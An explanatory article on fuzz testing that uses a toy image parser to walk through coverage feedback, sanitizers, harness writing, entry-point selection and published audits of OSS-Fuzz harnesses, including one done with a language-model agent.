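# Human expertise in fuzzing: harnesses, seed inputs, grammars and the removal of blockers

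## What a fuzzer does alone and what people supply

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, is a way of finding errors in software using a program called a fuzzer, which generates very large numbers of inputs, runs the code under test on them and records failures. The name comes from a 1988 class project at the University of Wisconsin, where Barton Miller's team fed random input to Unix utilities and crashed between a quarter and a third of those they tried. In those first fuzzers, the result of one run had no effect on the next. Most fuzzers today are coverage-guided, meaning they measure what code each input reaches and build on the inputs that reach new code. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, did much to make this the normal way to fuzz.

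### The loop

Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, write the method down in thirteen lines of pseudocode. A person hands the fuzzer a program and a seed corpus, that is, a set of sample inputs. The fuzzer runs the program on the samples, notes which code they reach, and then repeats these steps until its time runs out:

1. Pick an input from the pool, which at first holds only the samples.
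2. Change it: flip a bit, add one to a number, delete or duplicate a block of bytes, join it to part of another input.
3. Run the program on the changed input and record which code it reaches.
4. If the run fails, save the input and report it.
5. If the run does not fail but reaches code that no earlier input reached, add the changed input to the pool. Otherwise throw it away.

The last step separates this from guessing. *libFuzzer*, the manual for a fuzzer that comes with the LLVM compiler project, contains a small demonstration. The function under test crashes only if its input begins with the three characters HI!, and it checks them one at a time. There are 16.8 million three-byte strings, and a blind search would need about that many runs on average. Starting with no samples, libFuzzer logs new coverage at runs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and the next thing it finds is the crash. An input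 that starts with H reaches one more branch, so the fuzzer adds it to the pool and then has only the remaining characters to get right.

"New code" here means a new edge. A compiled program consists of basic blocks, which are straight runs of instructions with no jumps inside them, and an edge is a jump from one block to another. The fuzzer records which edges an input causes, called edge coverage, by reading small counters that the compiler inserts into the program. LLVM's documentation illustrates why edges are more useful than blocks with a function of three blocks: A tests whether a pointer is valid, B writes through the pointer, and C returns. A run from A to B to C covers every block but not the jump straight from A to C, which happens when the pointer is null. If the fuzzer counted blocks, it would then discard the first input with a null pointer because that input reaches no new block.

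Edge coverage is still a coarse measure. It does not record the order in which blocks run, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, so two inputs that send data through the same plug-ins in different orders can look identical. It also does not record the values that variables take.

### A toy image parser

Take a library that reads images in an invented format, a simplified relative of PNG:

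```
file  = signature (4 bytes), then any number of chunks
chunk = length (2 bytes), type (4 bytes), payload, checksum (4 bytes)
```

An application uses the library through five calls. *Open* takes the file's bytes and checks the signature and checksums, *set option* changes the library's settings, *read palette* copies the image's colour table from a PLTE chunk, *decode* produces the pixels, and *close* frees the memory. The library's one bug is that *read palette* never checks how many entries the file contains before copying them into a buffer with room for 256 three-byte entries, or 768 bytes. The library also has an extension feature, which is off unless the application turns it on through *set option*.

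The smallest file that triggers the bug holds 257 palette entries and is 785 bytes long. libFuzzer can reach that size, since it goes up to 4,096 bytes when it has neither sample files nor a limit from the user. The feedback is a bigger obstacle. Suppose *read palette* copies the entries in a loop. AFL counts how often the program takes each edge, but only in bands, the highest of which is 128 times or more. It therefore registers an increase from 30 entries to 130 as progress, but not one from 130 to 257. Beyond 128 entries, the fuzzer depends on luck to write a large number into the length field of a file long enough to match it.

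Even then the run may not fail, because the 257th entry puts three bytes past the end of the buffer, and in C those bytes may overwrite nothing important. The program then carries on, and the fuzzer has nothing to report. A sanitizer is instrumentation that turns a silent error like this into a visible crash. *AddressSanitizer*, by Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, describes one that detects this kind of overflow. It keeps one "shadow" byte for every eight bytes of the program's memory. The program finds the shadow byte's address by dividing the original address by eight and adding a constant. The shadow byte is zero if the program may access all eight bytes and negative if it may access none. The sanitizer surrounds each buffer with a redzone, a strip of memory that the program may not access, and the instrumented program checks the shadow byte before each read or write. If the parser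 allocates its palette buffer on the heap, the buffer has 96 shadow bytes of value zero, followed by a negative one for the redzone. The first byte of entry 257 falls in the redzone, so the program stops with a report.

This check misses a write that jumps over the redzone into another live buffer, but a copy that runs on too long, as this one does, always hits the redzone. Serebryany and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 73% from this checking, and LLVM's current manual, *AddressSanitizer*, gives a factor of two as typical.

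A fuzzer cannot start any of this on its own, because the toy parser is a library. A fuzzer can launch a stand-alone program and give it a file because the program has a main function, where execution starts. A library has no main function, so its code runs only when another program calls it. Somebody has to write a harness (also called a "fuzz target" or "fuzz driver"), the code that turns the fuzzer's bytes into calls on the code under test. libFuzzer supplies a main function and calls the harness repeatedly in the same process, each time with a new array of bytes. The person who writes the harness decides what to do with that array.

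### What each contribution does

To fuzz the toy parser, someone must first choose an entry point, the function at which fuzzed data enters the code under test. *Open* is a good choice because it receives untrusted files, while the internal checksum routine is a poor one because it leads to no code worth testing. The harness passes the fuzzed bytes to *open*, then calls *read palette*, *decode* and *close*. Without the call to *read palette*, it would never execute the faulty line, however long it ran.

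The person collects a few small valid images as seeds, at least one with a palette, so that the fuzzer starts past the signature check with a well-formed PLTE chunk to enlarge. A dictionary is a list of short byte strings that the fuzzer may insert, and here it would hold the signature and the chunk types. Some of this help may be unnecessary, because libFuzzer also intercepts comparisons as the program runs and uses the two values compared to guide its changes, which can give it the signature without a dictionary. Blind guessing at a thousand runs a second would take about fifty days if the parser compares all four signature bytes at once, since the fuzzer gets no feedback from matching only two.

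A grammar is a set of rules the fuzzer can use to generate well-formed inputs, or to change them while keeping them well-formed. With a grammar, the fuzzer can build a chunk of 300 palette entries whose length field matches the payload.

The remaining obstacle is the checksum. Almost any change to a payload makes the stored checksum wrong, and *open* then rejects the file, so the fuzzer never reaches the rest of the library. Comparison tracing helps less here than it did with the signature, because the correct value changes whenever the payload does. The checksum is a fuzz blocker, a condition in the code or the harness that keeps the fuzzer from reaching a region of code. The usual remedy is a special build of the library that skips the checksum test. LLVM proposes a common build switch for such changes and gives PNG's checksums as an example of where to use it.

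The last part is the oracle, which determines whether a run has failed. AddressSanitizer is enough to catch the palette overflow. To catch wrong colours as well, the person has to add a check, for instance by decoding the same file with a second library and comparing the pixels.

### Four kinds of knowledge

These contributions draw on four kinds of knowledge: the input format, the correct use of the interface, which states are reachable, and what counts as a failure. People often have one kind without the others. For example, somebody who wrote the specification of an image format may never have used the library being fuzzed, while a developer who calls that library every day may not know how the format's data is laid out.

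A fuzzer can recover a good part of the input format without help because it records which code runs, and mistakes in the format change that. For example, a file with the right signature gets further into the program than a file with the wrong one.

A person has to make sure that the harness uses the interface correctly. The harness fixes the order of the calls, and changing the input bytes does not change that order unless the harness provides for it. The fuzzing loop also cannot detect a wrong order. If the harness calls *read palette* after *close*, AddressSanitizer accurately reports a use of freed memory, but the mistake is in the harness rather than the library. This is called a harness-induced crash. LLVM does not expect AddressSanitizer to produce false positives, but that claim covers only whether the memory error took place. Someone who has read the library's documentation has to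 determine whether the harness or the library was at fault.

Knowledge of reachable states means knowing the conditions under which code can run. In the toy parser, an input file cannot switch on the extension feature. That takes a call to *set option*. If the harness never makes this call, the fuzzer will never reach the extension code, however long it runs. Knowing the reachable states also helps people judge how serious a crash is. A crash in the extension code matters much less if no application turns the extension on for untrusted files.

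What counts as a failure is the only thing the loop cannot discover, even in principle, because step 4 takes it as given. Some failure criteria are default settings, which may not suit every project. For example, libFuzzer treats a run as a failure if it takes longer than 1,200 seconds or uses more than 2,048 megabytes of memory. Other failures need a purpose-built check. Google (2017) cites an error in how OpenSSL, the encryption library, carried digits in its arithmetic. Such an error can produce a wrong number without causing a crash, so the test needs an independent source of the right number to detect it.

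### The loop at scale

OSS-Fuzz, which Google launched in 2016, is a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. According to Ding and Le Goues, a project's developers write the harnesses, supply the build instructions and fix the bugs. The service compiles each new version, runs the fuzzers, discards duplicate crashes, shrinks the crashing input, narrows down which code change introduced the fault, files a report and later checks the fix. Ding and Le Goues counted 23,907 bugs in 316 projects between May 2016 and October 2020. Only 438, about 2%, were writes beyond a buffer like the one in the toy parser, while 4,054 were timeouts.

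The service has grown a great deal since. According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025, and GitHub has since put the number of projects above 1,300. It now also proposes patches. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced a system that writes and tests repairs for memory errors in C and C++ projects. They still list harness upkeep among maintainers' burdens.

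These figures can be read as a success of search without understanding, since a procedure with no model of images, documents or encryption found tens of thousands of errors that developers had missed. They can also be read as a joint result, because someone had first built each project for fuzzing, chosen where the data should enter and written the calls. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) leans towards the second reading. It reviews 44 papers on human involvement and lists the tasks where automation struggles: generating inputs whose parts must agree in meaning, reaching program states that lie behind several conditions at once, and explaining why a search has stalled. It argues that people should be able to step in while the fuzzer is running, whereas most current tools involve them only before and after.

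Comparison tracing already supplies some facts about formats that a person once had to write into a dictionary, and automation might supply other kinds of knowledge too. A list of present weaknesses therefore can't settle whether the fuzzing loop replaces people's knowledge of a program or depends on it.

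## Choosing what to fuzz and where to enter it

Picking an entry point for the toy parser was easy because only one of its five public functions takes a file. In *Fuzzing Made Easy #5*, Heuse (2026) counts about 265 public functions in one build of Mbed TLS, a library for encrypted connections. Many of them only read or change settings and never process outside data. A tester who starts with the easiest function to call can waste a week on one of these before reaching the code that parses certificates. Heuse would eventually fuzz almost everything an attacker can reach, so he focuses on what order to do it in.

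### From untrusted data to risky code

He first lists the data an attacker could supply. For Mbed TLS, that means everything that arrives over the network, including the other side's certificates. The server's own private key and the settings in the application's code count as trusted. A function's declaration isn't enough to show whether an attacker could control its inputs, since a settings structure may hold values that another part of the program copied from the network. It also depends on how people use the library. A certificate file is safe enough if the administrator made it, but not if a stranger uploaded it.

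The tester next lists every function where untrusted data enters, noting whether the attacker is remote and whether they have to log in first. The tester then follows the data from each function to an operation where a mistake would do damage, such as a copy whose length comes from the input, and notes what an input has to get past on the way. Mbed TLS has two routes to its certificate parser. An application can pass a certificate straight to the parser, which runs before the library checks any signature. A certificate can also arrive during a connection, after passing through the code that reads network records and handles the handshake. Fuzzing the parser directly takes less work because it avoids that code. Heuse's final ranking of five targets puts the certificate parser and related parsers first, the full server handshake second, and the functions that load saved sessions last.

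The saved sessions show why he separates three meanings of "reachable". A server can give a client an encrypted ticket for resuming a session later. When the client returns the ticket, the server decrypts it with a key that only the server holds and passes the result to a function that loads the session. The loader is reachable in the call graph, the map of which functions call which. But a fuzzer that mutates tickets almost never reaches it, because a changed ticket fails the authentication check. For the same reason, a remote attacker can't choose what the loader receives.

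### Entering deep

The loader is also a public function, so a harness can skip the ticket and pass it fuzzed data directly. Entering this deep saves the time each run would spend on earlier stages, and every byte the fuzzer changes goes to the code of interest.

The drawback is that the harness also loses whatever the earlier stages guarantee. Suppose the toy parser's *open* rejects any chunk whose stated length runs past the end of the file. A harness that calls an internal chunk reader directly could pass it ten bytes of payload and a length of 60,000. The reader would read past the end of the payload and crash, but no file could cause that crash through *open*.

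*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule. Two of its four principles concern the harness's own code and its correct use of the library. The third, security boundary respect (P3), requires that any crash a harness causes be at a line where a harness using only public functions could also cause a crash. The palette overflow meets this requirement because calling *open* and then *read palette* triggers it, but the crash in the chunk reader does not.

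No program can decide P3 in general, so QuartetFuzz, their harness generator, approximates it. It picks the internal functions that implement a feature, traces their callers back to public functions, and enters at the public function with the shortest path to the feature. If there is none, it enters at an internal function that bypasses as few checks as possible. This is meant to prevent false alarms, which can be very common. Sheng and colleagues cite AFGen, an earlier generator, for which 53% of 660 crashes were false alarms before it checked them against the constraints on how the code may be called, and about 5% afterwards.

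P3 has a gap. A crash in the session loader passes its test because the loader is public, even though a remote client can't cause the crash. Heuse would still fuzz the loader, but he would label the findings as what happens if someone corrupts the server's stored sessions or breaks the protection on the tickets. Whenever a harness skips a stage, he asks that it rebuild everything that stage would have guaranteed. The list can be long. For example, when Mbed TLS decrypts a network record, it also removes padding, enforces length limits and tracks the record's place in the sequence.

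Maintainers partly decide where the boundary lies. Sheng and colleagues don't apply P3 to harnesses written by a library's own developers, on the grounds that developers can cross a boundary knowingly and take responsibility for doing so. *FuzzAgent* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for fuzzing libraries, reports that 108 suspected bugs passed the system's checks and that six of them were dropped after maintainers responded. The paper proposes keeping a record, for each library, of the input sizes the maintainers accept and the kinds of report they decline.

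Practitioners also disagree somewhat about how much code one harness should cover. SRLabs' *Fuzzing Made Easy #2* (2025) recommends one function or a small group of related functions per harness, because a fuzzer run on a whole program may need months to reach even moderate coverage. Heuse, writing a year later in the same series, thinks people overdo this. Small harnesses miss bugs that arise between stages, for example when a parser passes something odd to the code that validates it. He wants at least one large harness that runs the target from end to end, in addition to focused ones. In his build of Mbed TLS, the server harness could reach 1,785 of roughly 2,660 functions, compared with about 940 for a certificate harness. These figures count functions reachable through possible call paths, and a fuzzer stuck at the handshake will run far fewer.

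### Three projects that were already being fuzzed

Antonio Morales of GitHub's Security Lab looked at three projects in which serious bugs had survived years of OSS-Fuzz.

GStreamer is the multimedia framework of the GNOME desktop. On Ubuntu it runs when someone plays a video, and also when someone opens a folder and the desktop makes thumbnails. In December 2024, Morales reported 29 new vulnerabilities in it, which he found with the help of a file generator he had written. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing GStreamer for seven years, with two harnesses that covered about 19% of the code. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 harnesses, and the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage. GStreamer lacked a map from the files it accepts to the code that handles them, and somebody to compare that map with the coverage report. Morales blames false confidence among developers, who enrol a project and assume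 that Google is now protecting it, even when the build fails and nothing runs.

Poppler, the library that Ubuntu's document viewer uses for PDF files, looked much better, with 16 harnesses and coverage of about 60%. But the viewer also opens DjVu files, an older format for scanned documents, using a different library, DjVuLibre, which was not in the OSS-Fuzz build. Morales found a critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre, and his colleague Kevin Backhouse turned it into an attack that takes over the machine when the victim opens a file. Finding this gap required knowing which libraries the viewer uses, because Poppler's coverage figure would have left out DjVuLibre even at 100%.

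Exiv2 reads and writes the metadata in image files, and programs such as GIMP and LibreOffice depend on it. It had been in OSS-Fuzz for more than three years, and fuzzing had found several vulnerabilities, when other researchers reported new ones in 2025. Morales attributes this to people who fuzz media formats concentrating on the code that reads files, because an attacker supplies the file, and giving less attention to the code that writes them. But a service that converts images or makes thumbnails reads a stranger's file and then writes a new one from its contents, so the writing code also handles the attacker's data. A tester has to know what people use the library for to recognise this.

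### Scoring the entry points

With hundreds of candidates, testers would like a number to sort by. Sheng and colleagues' fourth principle, entry point adequacy or P4, requires that an entry point lead to the code the harness is meant to test and that some risky memory operation lie behind it. They measure the second part with a "danger score", adapted from *IntelliGen* (2021), a system that writes harnesses automatically:

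```
danger(f) = sum of  unsafe(g) / d(f, g)
            over every function g that f can reach
```

Here unsafe(g) is the number of memory operations in g, such as copies, allocations and pointer uses. The distance d(f, g) is the number of calls it takes to get from f to g. The search stops after 20 calls. Dividing by distance favours code close to the entry point, which a fuzzer without sample files has the best chance of reaching.

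Here is the score on the toy parser, with invented counts and only the functions that each public function calls:

| Public function | Functions behind it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *decode* | unpack pixels: 6 operations, 1 call away; look up colours: 4 operations, 2 calls away | 6/1 + 4/2 = 8 |
| *open* | split into chunks: 4 operations, 1 call away; compute checksum: 2 operations, 2 calls away | 4/1 + 2/2 = 5 |
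| *read palette* | find chunk: 1 operation, 1 call away; copy entries: 4 operations, 2 calls away | 1/1 + 4/2 = 3 |
| *set option* | store value: 1 operation, 1 call away | 1/1 = 1 |

The parser's only bug is reached through *read palette*, which comes third. The score counts memory operations whether or not the code checks them first, so *read palette* would still score 3 if the developers added the missing limit of 256 entries. The score also doesn't account for data passed between functions through memory. *Open*, the only function that receives the file, stores it in memory and returns, and *read palette* reads it later. No call connects the two functions, so the dangerous copy adds nothing to the score of *open*.

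The extension feature shows another weakness. Suppose *decode* calls the extension through a function pointer, a variable that holds the address of the code to run, and *set option* sets that variable. An analysis that examines the source without running it may not identify that code. The extension would then add nothing to the score of *decode*, even if it contained many risky operations.

This happened to QuartetFuzz with libvpx, a video library. Indirect calls hid so much of its VP9 encoder that the encoder scored zero. A language model ranked it third despite the score, and the harness found two memory-related bugs that the maintainers confirmed. Applying P4 by score alone would have excluded the encoder. An entry in the font library FreeType scored only 1.0 but led to what Sheng and colleagues rate as their most severe bug, though FreeType's maintainers have not confirmed it. Conversely,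 the maintainers of the Mongoose networking library rejected a report from an entry that ranked first with a score of 32.5.

On the whole, the ranking still seems to help. QuartetFuzz proposed five to ten features in each of 23 projects and kept the top five. Of the 40 bugs it reported that maintainers did not reject, 40% came from the feature ranked first and 70% from the top two. The language model had ranked some of these features without a score, so the formula can't explain the whole result. Sheng and colleagues then took five projects where the top five features had produced bugs, wrote harnesses for the features ranked sixth to tenth, and ran each for ten hours. They found two cases of running out of memory but no new memory-safety crashes, and concluded that the ranking had exhausted the bugs that could practically be found. That conclusion is too strong, because all those runs began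 without sample files. When the team gave samples to 14 harnesses that had found nothing, they found five more bugs, three of them in two of the same five projects.

Fuzz Introspector's guide *Get ideas for new fuzz targets* suggests looking for functions with "parse" or "decode" in their names, and for functions that lead to a lot of complex code that no existing harness reaches. *Machine Learning for Vulnerability Detection as Target Oracle* (2025) proposes using a trained vulnerability detector to choose the functions. In its first experiment, GPT-4 wrote a working harness for a function with a known flaw, but fuzzing found nothing because the harness limited the image size and the flaw needed a large image.

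### Neglect or missing knowledge

Neglect alone largely explains one of Morales's three cases, GStreamer, where the coverage figure was public and anyone could see that 19% was low. In the other two, somebody had to know where new harnesses belonged. OSS-Fuzz could have run a hundred more harnesses on Poppler's own code without executing a line of DjVuLibre, and more harnesses for reading metadata would not have tested how Exiv2 writes it.

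Tools can supply part of that knowledge. Heuse ran a reachability tool on the eight harnesses that come with Mbed TLS and found several functions that none of them could reach. One reads data that a client sends before the handshake is complete, and another loads a saved connection. The tool lists both as gaps, but a person had to point out that only the first is open to an ordinary remote attacker. A library missing from the build would not appear in the list.

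Language models can also supply some of this expertise. Sheng and colleagues took 100 harnesses written by people and gave their agent a description of the feature that each one tests. In 91 cases, the agent's choice of entry points included the function that the person had chosen. In the 40 cases where the description did not name the function, the agent still included it 35 times. People had already decided which features to write harnesses for in this test. In the 23-project trial, the agent made that decision as well, and maintainers fixed or confirmed 29 of its 42 reports. However, it worked from the source code of one project at a time, and Poppler's source alone does not show that the viewer opens DjVu files with another library.

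## Writing the harness

Once the tester has picked an entry point, someone has to write the code that calls it. For the toy parser, this code turns each array of bytes into calls to *set option*, *open*, *read palette*, *decode* and *close*.

### A harness for the toy parser

The author first decides what each byte of the input means. Most of the bytes should form the image file. The file can't switch on the extension feature, though, so the harness takes that choice from the first byte:

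```
harness(data, size):
    if size < 1: return
    extension_on = lowest bit of data[0]
    file = data[1] onwards
```

The harness should read the switch from the first byte and pass only the remaining bytes to *open*. If it passed the whole array, the switch would have the same value for every valid file, because they all start with the same signature, and the fuzzer could test only one of the two settings on them. SRLabs gives the general rule that each byte should influence the program in only one way. FuzzedDataProvider, a helper from the LLVM project, makes this easier because it extracts numbers and strings from the input and never uses a byte twice. Pieces of variable length should come last, because lengthening a string in the middle shifts every byte after it and changes what those bytes mean. The drawback of a separate switch byte is that ordinary image files need an extra byte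 in front before they can serve as seeds.

The harness checks the input's length because fuzzers send empty inputs, and reading the first byte of an empty array is an error in the harness. A higher minimum would be a mistake here, although SRLabs recommends one equal to the smallest input the target can use, so that the fuzzer doesn't waste time on fragments. An attacker can send a two-byte file, so *open* has to handle one, and a harness that returns early on short files never tests whether it does.

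The next lines set up the library:

```
    set_option(EXTENSION, extension_on)
    image = open(file)
    if image is an error: return
```

To write them, the author has to know two things about the toy library's interface: settings must be in place before *open*, and a failed *open* leaves nothing to close. The example programs that come with a library are usually a good guide to such rules, according to SRLabs' *Fuzzing Made Easy #1* (2025), which turns an example from the XML library libxml2 into a harness. The toy library's settings apply to the whole library, not to one image, and all runs share a process, so the settings carry over from one run to the next. The harness therefore calls *set option* every time, with "on" or "off". If it only ever switched the extension on, the extension would stay on for every later input.

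The last part uses the image and releases it:

```
    palette = read_palette(image)
    if palette is not an error: read every entry
    pixels = decode(image)
    if pixels is not an error:
        read every pixel
        if number of pixels != width * height: abort
    close(image)
```

The harness reads the entries and pixels because a function can return a damaged object without crashing. If *decode* returned a buffer shorter than the size it reported, AddressSanitizer would detect the error only when something read past the end. In the libxml2 harness, the call that takes the input returns a reader object, and a loop then has to read through the whole document. Compilers can also remove a read if nothing uses its result. *Writing Fuzzing Harnesses*, a guide from the security company Trail of Bits, prevents this in one example by printing the result, although it also warns that logging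 slows a fuzzer down. Adding the values to a variable that the compiler must keep also prevents the removal and takes less time.

The comparison with width times height is an invariant, a condition that always holds unless the library has a bug. The abort turns a wrong answer into a crash that the fuzzer can record. The author has to be sure of the condition, because any legitimate exception to it produces a false alarm.

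Finally, *close* runs on every path after a successful *open*, even if reading the palette or decoding failed. Besides preventing leaks, this tests the library's cleanup code. Sheng and colleagues found a memory error that surfaced during cleanup in ICU, a library for handling international text. When ICU's constructor for a text-conversion rule returned early, it left some pointers unset, and the destructor then freed them. A harness that never destroyed the object would have missed the error.

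### Repeatability, speed and scope

A harness should do the same thing every time it gets the same input. AFL++, the successor to AFL, displays a "stability" percentage that falls when it doesn't. SRLabs warns that a fuzzer may discard a real crash if it can't reproduce it. Causes of inconsistent behavior include leftover settings, threads that are still running when the harness returns, the system clock and random numbers. SRLabs fixes the seed for random numbers, while Trail of Bits takes it from the fuzzed input. The second method seems better if the random values affect which code runs, since the fuzzer can then try different values and still reproduce any crash.

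The harness also has to be fast. Chromium's *Efficient Fuzzing Guide*, written for the browser's developers, calls for at least 1,000 runs a second on the developer's own machine, or 86 million a day. Printing and file access slow the harness down because each requires a call into the operating system. The guide also advises doing setup once at the start instead of on every run, which conflicts somewhat with starting each run from a clean state. For example, SRLabs shows a harness for the network monitor ntopng that creates a network interface once and feeds every fuzzed packet to it. This is safe only if no packet changes how the program handles the next one.

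Trail of Bits recommends a maximum input size as well as a minimum. A maximum saves time but can hide bugs. A harness that rejected anything over 512 bytes would never find the palette overflow, which only a file of at least 785 bytes can trigger. A maximum also doesn't reliably limit memory use, because a small file can make a library allocate a lot of memory. Sheng and colleagues capped inputs at about four megabytes for the image library libwebp and one megabyte for the JSON library RapidJSON, and both harnesses still ran out of memory.

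The guides differ on whether one harness should test several operations. Some harnesses use the first byte to choose which function receives the rest of the input. SRLabs advises against this when the functions expect different formats, because the fuzzer then has to learn several formats at once, and an input that makes progress with one is of little use for another. Trail of Bits accepts the design for related operations on the same kind of data, because they can share one pool of inputs and the fuzzer can find bugs in how they interact. Like SRLabs, it would use separate harnesses for formats as different as PNG images and TCP packets. In the toy parser, *read palette* and *decode* take the same file, so they belong in one harness, but the harness above always calls them in the same order. If the order matters, the harness could use a second bit of the first byte to choose it.

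Two of Sheng and colleagues' comparisons show how much such choices can matter. A hand-written harness for the font library HarfBuzz reads part of its input as a list of operations and performs them. It covered 7.3% of the code's lines, while a machine-written one that made a single fixed pass covered 3.1%. For the WebAssembly toolkit WABT, the machine-written harness did better. It let the input turn each feature on or off and covered 59%, while a hand-written one that kept the defaults covered 51%. These are single cases, and each run lasted ten minutes and used no sample files.

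### Three faulty versions

Suppose the author wants to know how often *decode* succeeds and adds a tally:

```
static codes[10000]
static n = 0
...
    codes[n] = result code of decode
    n = n + 1
```

Static variables keep their values between runs, so the 10,001st time the harness calls *decode*, it writes past the end of its own array and AddressSanitizer stops the program. The fuzzer saves the current input as the cause of the crash, but when the developer runs that file alone, *n* starts at zero and the harness doesn't crash. The mistake may not show up under another fuzzer. In Trail of Bits' example for AFL++, the process restarts after 10,000 inputs, so this harness would never crash. Forgetting *close* causes a similar problem. If each image takes 100 kilobytes, the process reaches libFuzzer's memory limit after about 20,000 successful calls to *open*, unless a leak detector reports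 the problem first.

The second version omits a check:

```
    image = open(file)
    pixels = decode(image)
```

Nearly all random inputs fail in *open*, so the crash comes within the first few runs. The crash report points to *decode*, so the crash looks like a bug in the library. A maintainer might see the mistake at once if *open* returned a null pointer, but finding the cause could take much longer if it returned a half-built image.

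Automatic harness generators have produced many harness-induced crashes like this. Sheng and colleagues cite an earlier system, NEXZZER, for which 94% of 7,291 crashes were attributed to misuse of the library. Maintainers bear much of the burden. When Sheng's team contacted 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about AI-generated harnesses, 58% never replied, and the main concern was false alarms from earlier tools.

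A third version throws the result away:

```
    image = open(file)
    if image is an error: return
    close(image)
```

The harness makes only legal calls, and it is fast and perfectly repeatable, but it never reaches the palette bug. The crash log alone would not distinguish it from a good harness on a library without bugs. The coverage report would reveal the problem, because it would show that *read palette* and *decode* never ran.

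### Logic correctness and protocol compliance

Sheng and colleagues try to define what is wrong with such harnesses in their first two principles. Logic correctness (P1) requires the harness to have no bugs of its own, such as leftover state, leaks or mishandled input. API protocol compliance (P2) requires it to call the library in a valid order, with valid arguments, and to create and release objects properly.

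To state P1 formally, let *H* be the harness and *calls(b)* the list of library calls, with their arguments, that *H* makes on input *b*. To *replay* these calls is to make them again in a fresh process without the harness.

```
P1: for every sequence of inputs b1, ..., bN:
      if no replay(calls(b1)), ..., replay(calls(bN)) crashes
          (checked with AddressSanitizer)
      then running H on b1, ..., bN in one process does not crash
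          (checked with AddressSanitizer and LeakSanitizer)
```

If the library calls cause no fault by themselves, the harness must not cause one either. The tally harness violates this rule because the sequence of runs crashes after 10,000 calls to *decode*, even though each run's library calls are harmless when replayed.

LeakSanitizer, which reports memory that the program never released, appears only in the second half of P1. If the first half also counted a leak as a crash, a harness that never calls *close* would satisfy P1 automatically, because replaying its calls also leaks an image and would make the "if" false.

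The same logic lets the second faulty version through. Replaying its calls means running *decode* on a failed image, which crashes without any help from the harness, so P1 has nothing to object to. P2 covers this case:

```
P2: for every input b and every library function f that H calls on b:
      the calls in calls(b) that concern f, in order, are in legal(f)
```

Here *legal(f)* is the set of permitted call sequences for *f*, including setup, cleanup and the handling of return values. For *decode*, the set includes a successful *open* followed by *decode* and then *close*, but not a failed *open* followed by *decode*. A harness can be incorrect under P2 even if nothing crashes.

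Neither formula can simply be computed. A replay makes no sense where an argument depends on the harness's own state, and no library writes down all of its legal sequences. Sheng and colleagues therefore replace the formulas with sixteen checks, eight for each principle. A language-model agent reads the harness, picks the checks that it seems most likely to fail, and writes an input to provoke each failure. It then runs the harness on that input, either under a debugger, to see which functions execute, or with the sanitizers on. Applied to the toy parser, five of the checks would look like this:

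| Check | Input | Sign of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | empty input | execution reaches *open* |
| Leftover state | two different inputs in a row | a sanitizer reports an error |
| Return values | file with a wrong signature | the branch that handles the error never runs |
| Cleanup | valid file with damaged pixels | LeakSanitizer finds an image still open |
| Object lifecycle | any valid file | *open* and *close* run, but nothing uses the image |

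The file with the wrong signature exposes the second faulty version. The lifecycle check exposes the third, which P2's formula catches only if *legal(open)* requires the harness to use the image. But two inputs in a row aren't enough to overflow the tally. A short fuzzing run might not overflow it either if it starts without sample files, since few inputs would pass the checksums and reach *decode*. The agent would have to notice the problem in the source code.

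Four of the sixteen checks rely on inspecting the code because no single input can trigger a failure. The language model also classifies each crash as caused by the harness or the library, so the procedure replaces part of the human judgement with the model's output.

### The audit of production harnesses

Sheng and colleagues applied the P1 and P2 checks to 586 harnesses that OSS-Fuzz already runs, from 70 C and C++ projects. They chose popular projects with a commit in the past month and a bug tracker they could use. The paper's introduction calls the audit manual, but its methods section describes an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which spent about ten minutes on each harness. The whole audit cost about $720.

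When the agent found a defect, it rewrote the harness, and the team fuzzed the old and new versions for 60 seconds each without sample files. They submitted a repair only if it covered at least as much code as the original. After five failed attempts, the agent dropped the finding as a false alarm. This rule spares maintainers some bad reports, but it could also discard real defects, because an illegal call sometimes reaches code that correct use doesn't, and removing it then lowers coverage.

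The audit found 53 violations in 28 projects, about one for every eleven harnesses. Maintainers had confirmed 45 of them and fixed 35 when the paper appeared. The paper's table lists 43 under P1 and 18 under P2, with eight counted under both, although its text describes protocol violations as the dominant failure.

Of the 35 fixed harnesses, 14 had been producing false crash reports. For the other 21, the paper reports coverage gains ranging from 2% to 29-fold. The small gains mean little, since each comes from a single one-minute comparison and the team had already filtered out any repair that lowered coverage. The large gains come from harnesses that had hardly been testing anything. One HarfBuzz harness read the input's memory address instead of the input itself, and correcting a single character raised its line coverage 29-fold. A harness for the graphics library cairo called two functions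 meant only for PDF output on an ordinary image. That put the image into an error state, so the drawing function returned immediately and the code the harness was meant to test never ran.

Two of the repairs exposed bugs in the libraries themselves. An OpenSSL harness had been calling functions in the wrong order, and correcting the order triggered a read past the end of a buffer in the code for DES, an old encryption method. Sheng and colleagues say this bug had been there for more than 25 years. OSS-Fuzz has existed only since 2016, so the faulty harness could have hidden the bug for only part of that time. In HTML Tidy, which corrects errors in web pages, adding a missing call to the clean-up function revealed a memory leak. Maintainers fixed both bugs.

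Experienced developers wrote these harnesses, other developers reviewed them, and Google's machines ran them continuously for years, but the defects remained. Silent defects can persist because a harness that skips most of its target produces no error to investigate, so running a harness for a long time is weak evidence that it works.

The audit flagged no violation in 42 of the 70 projects, and three projects (ICU, Little CMS and zlib) account for 16 of the 53 violations, so it doesn't show that experts generally write bad harnesses. It also doesn't give a reliable defect rate for OSS-Fuzz as a whole, because popular, active projects may have better harnesses than the rest and the audit did not measure how many defects the agent missed. Most of the violations had no known security consequence. Two of the 53 repairs uncovered a library bug, though longer runs with sample files might have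 uncovered more.

Machine-written harnesses also had many defects. When the team's own system generated new harnesses, it traced 44 of 81 crashes to errors in the harness and corrected those errors before reporting anything. The agent could also be wrong about the rules of an interface. In the audit, it added null-pointer checks to a harness for elfutils, a set of tools for program files. The team withdrew the report after a maintainer explained that the two cleanup functions involved already accept null pointers.

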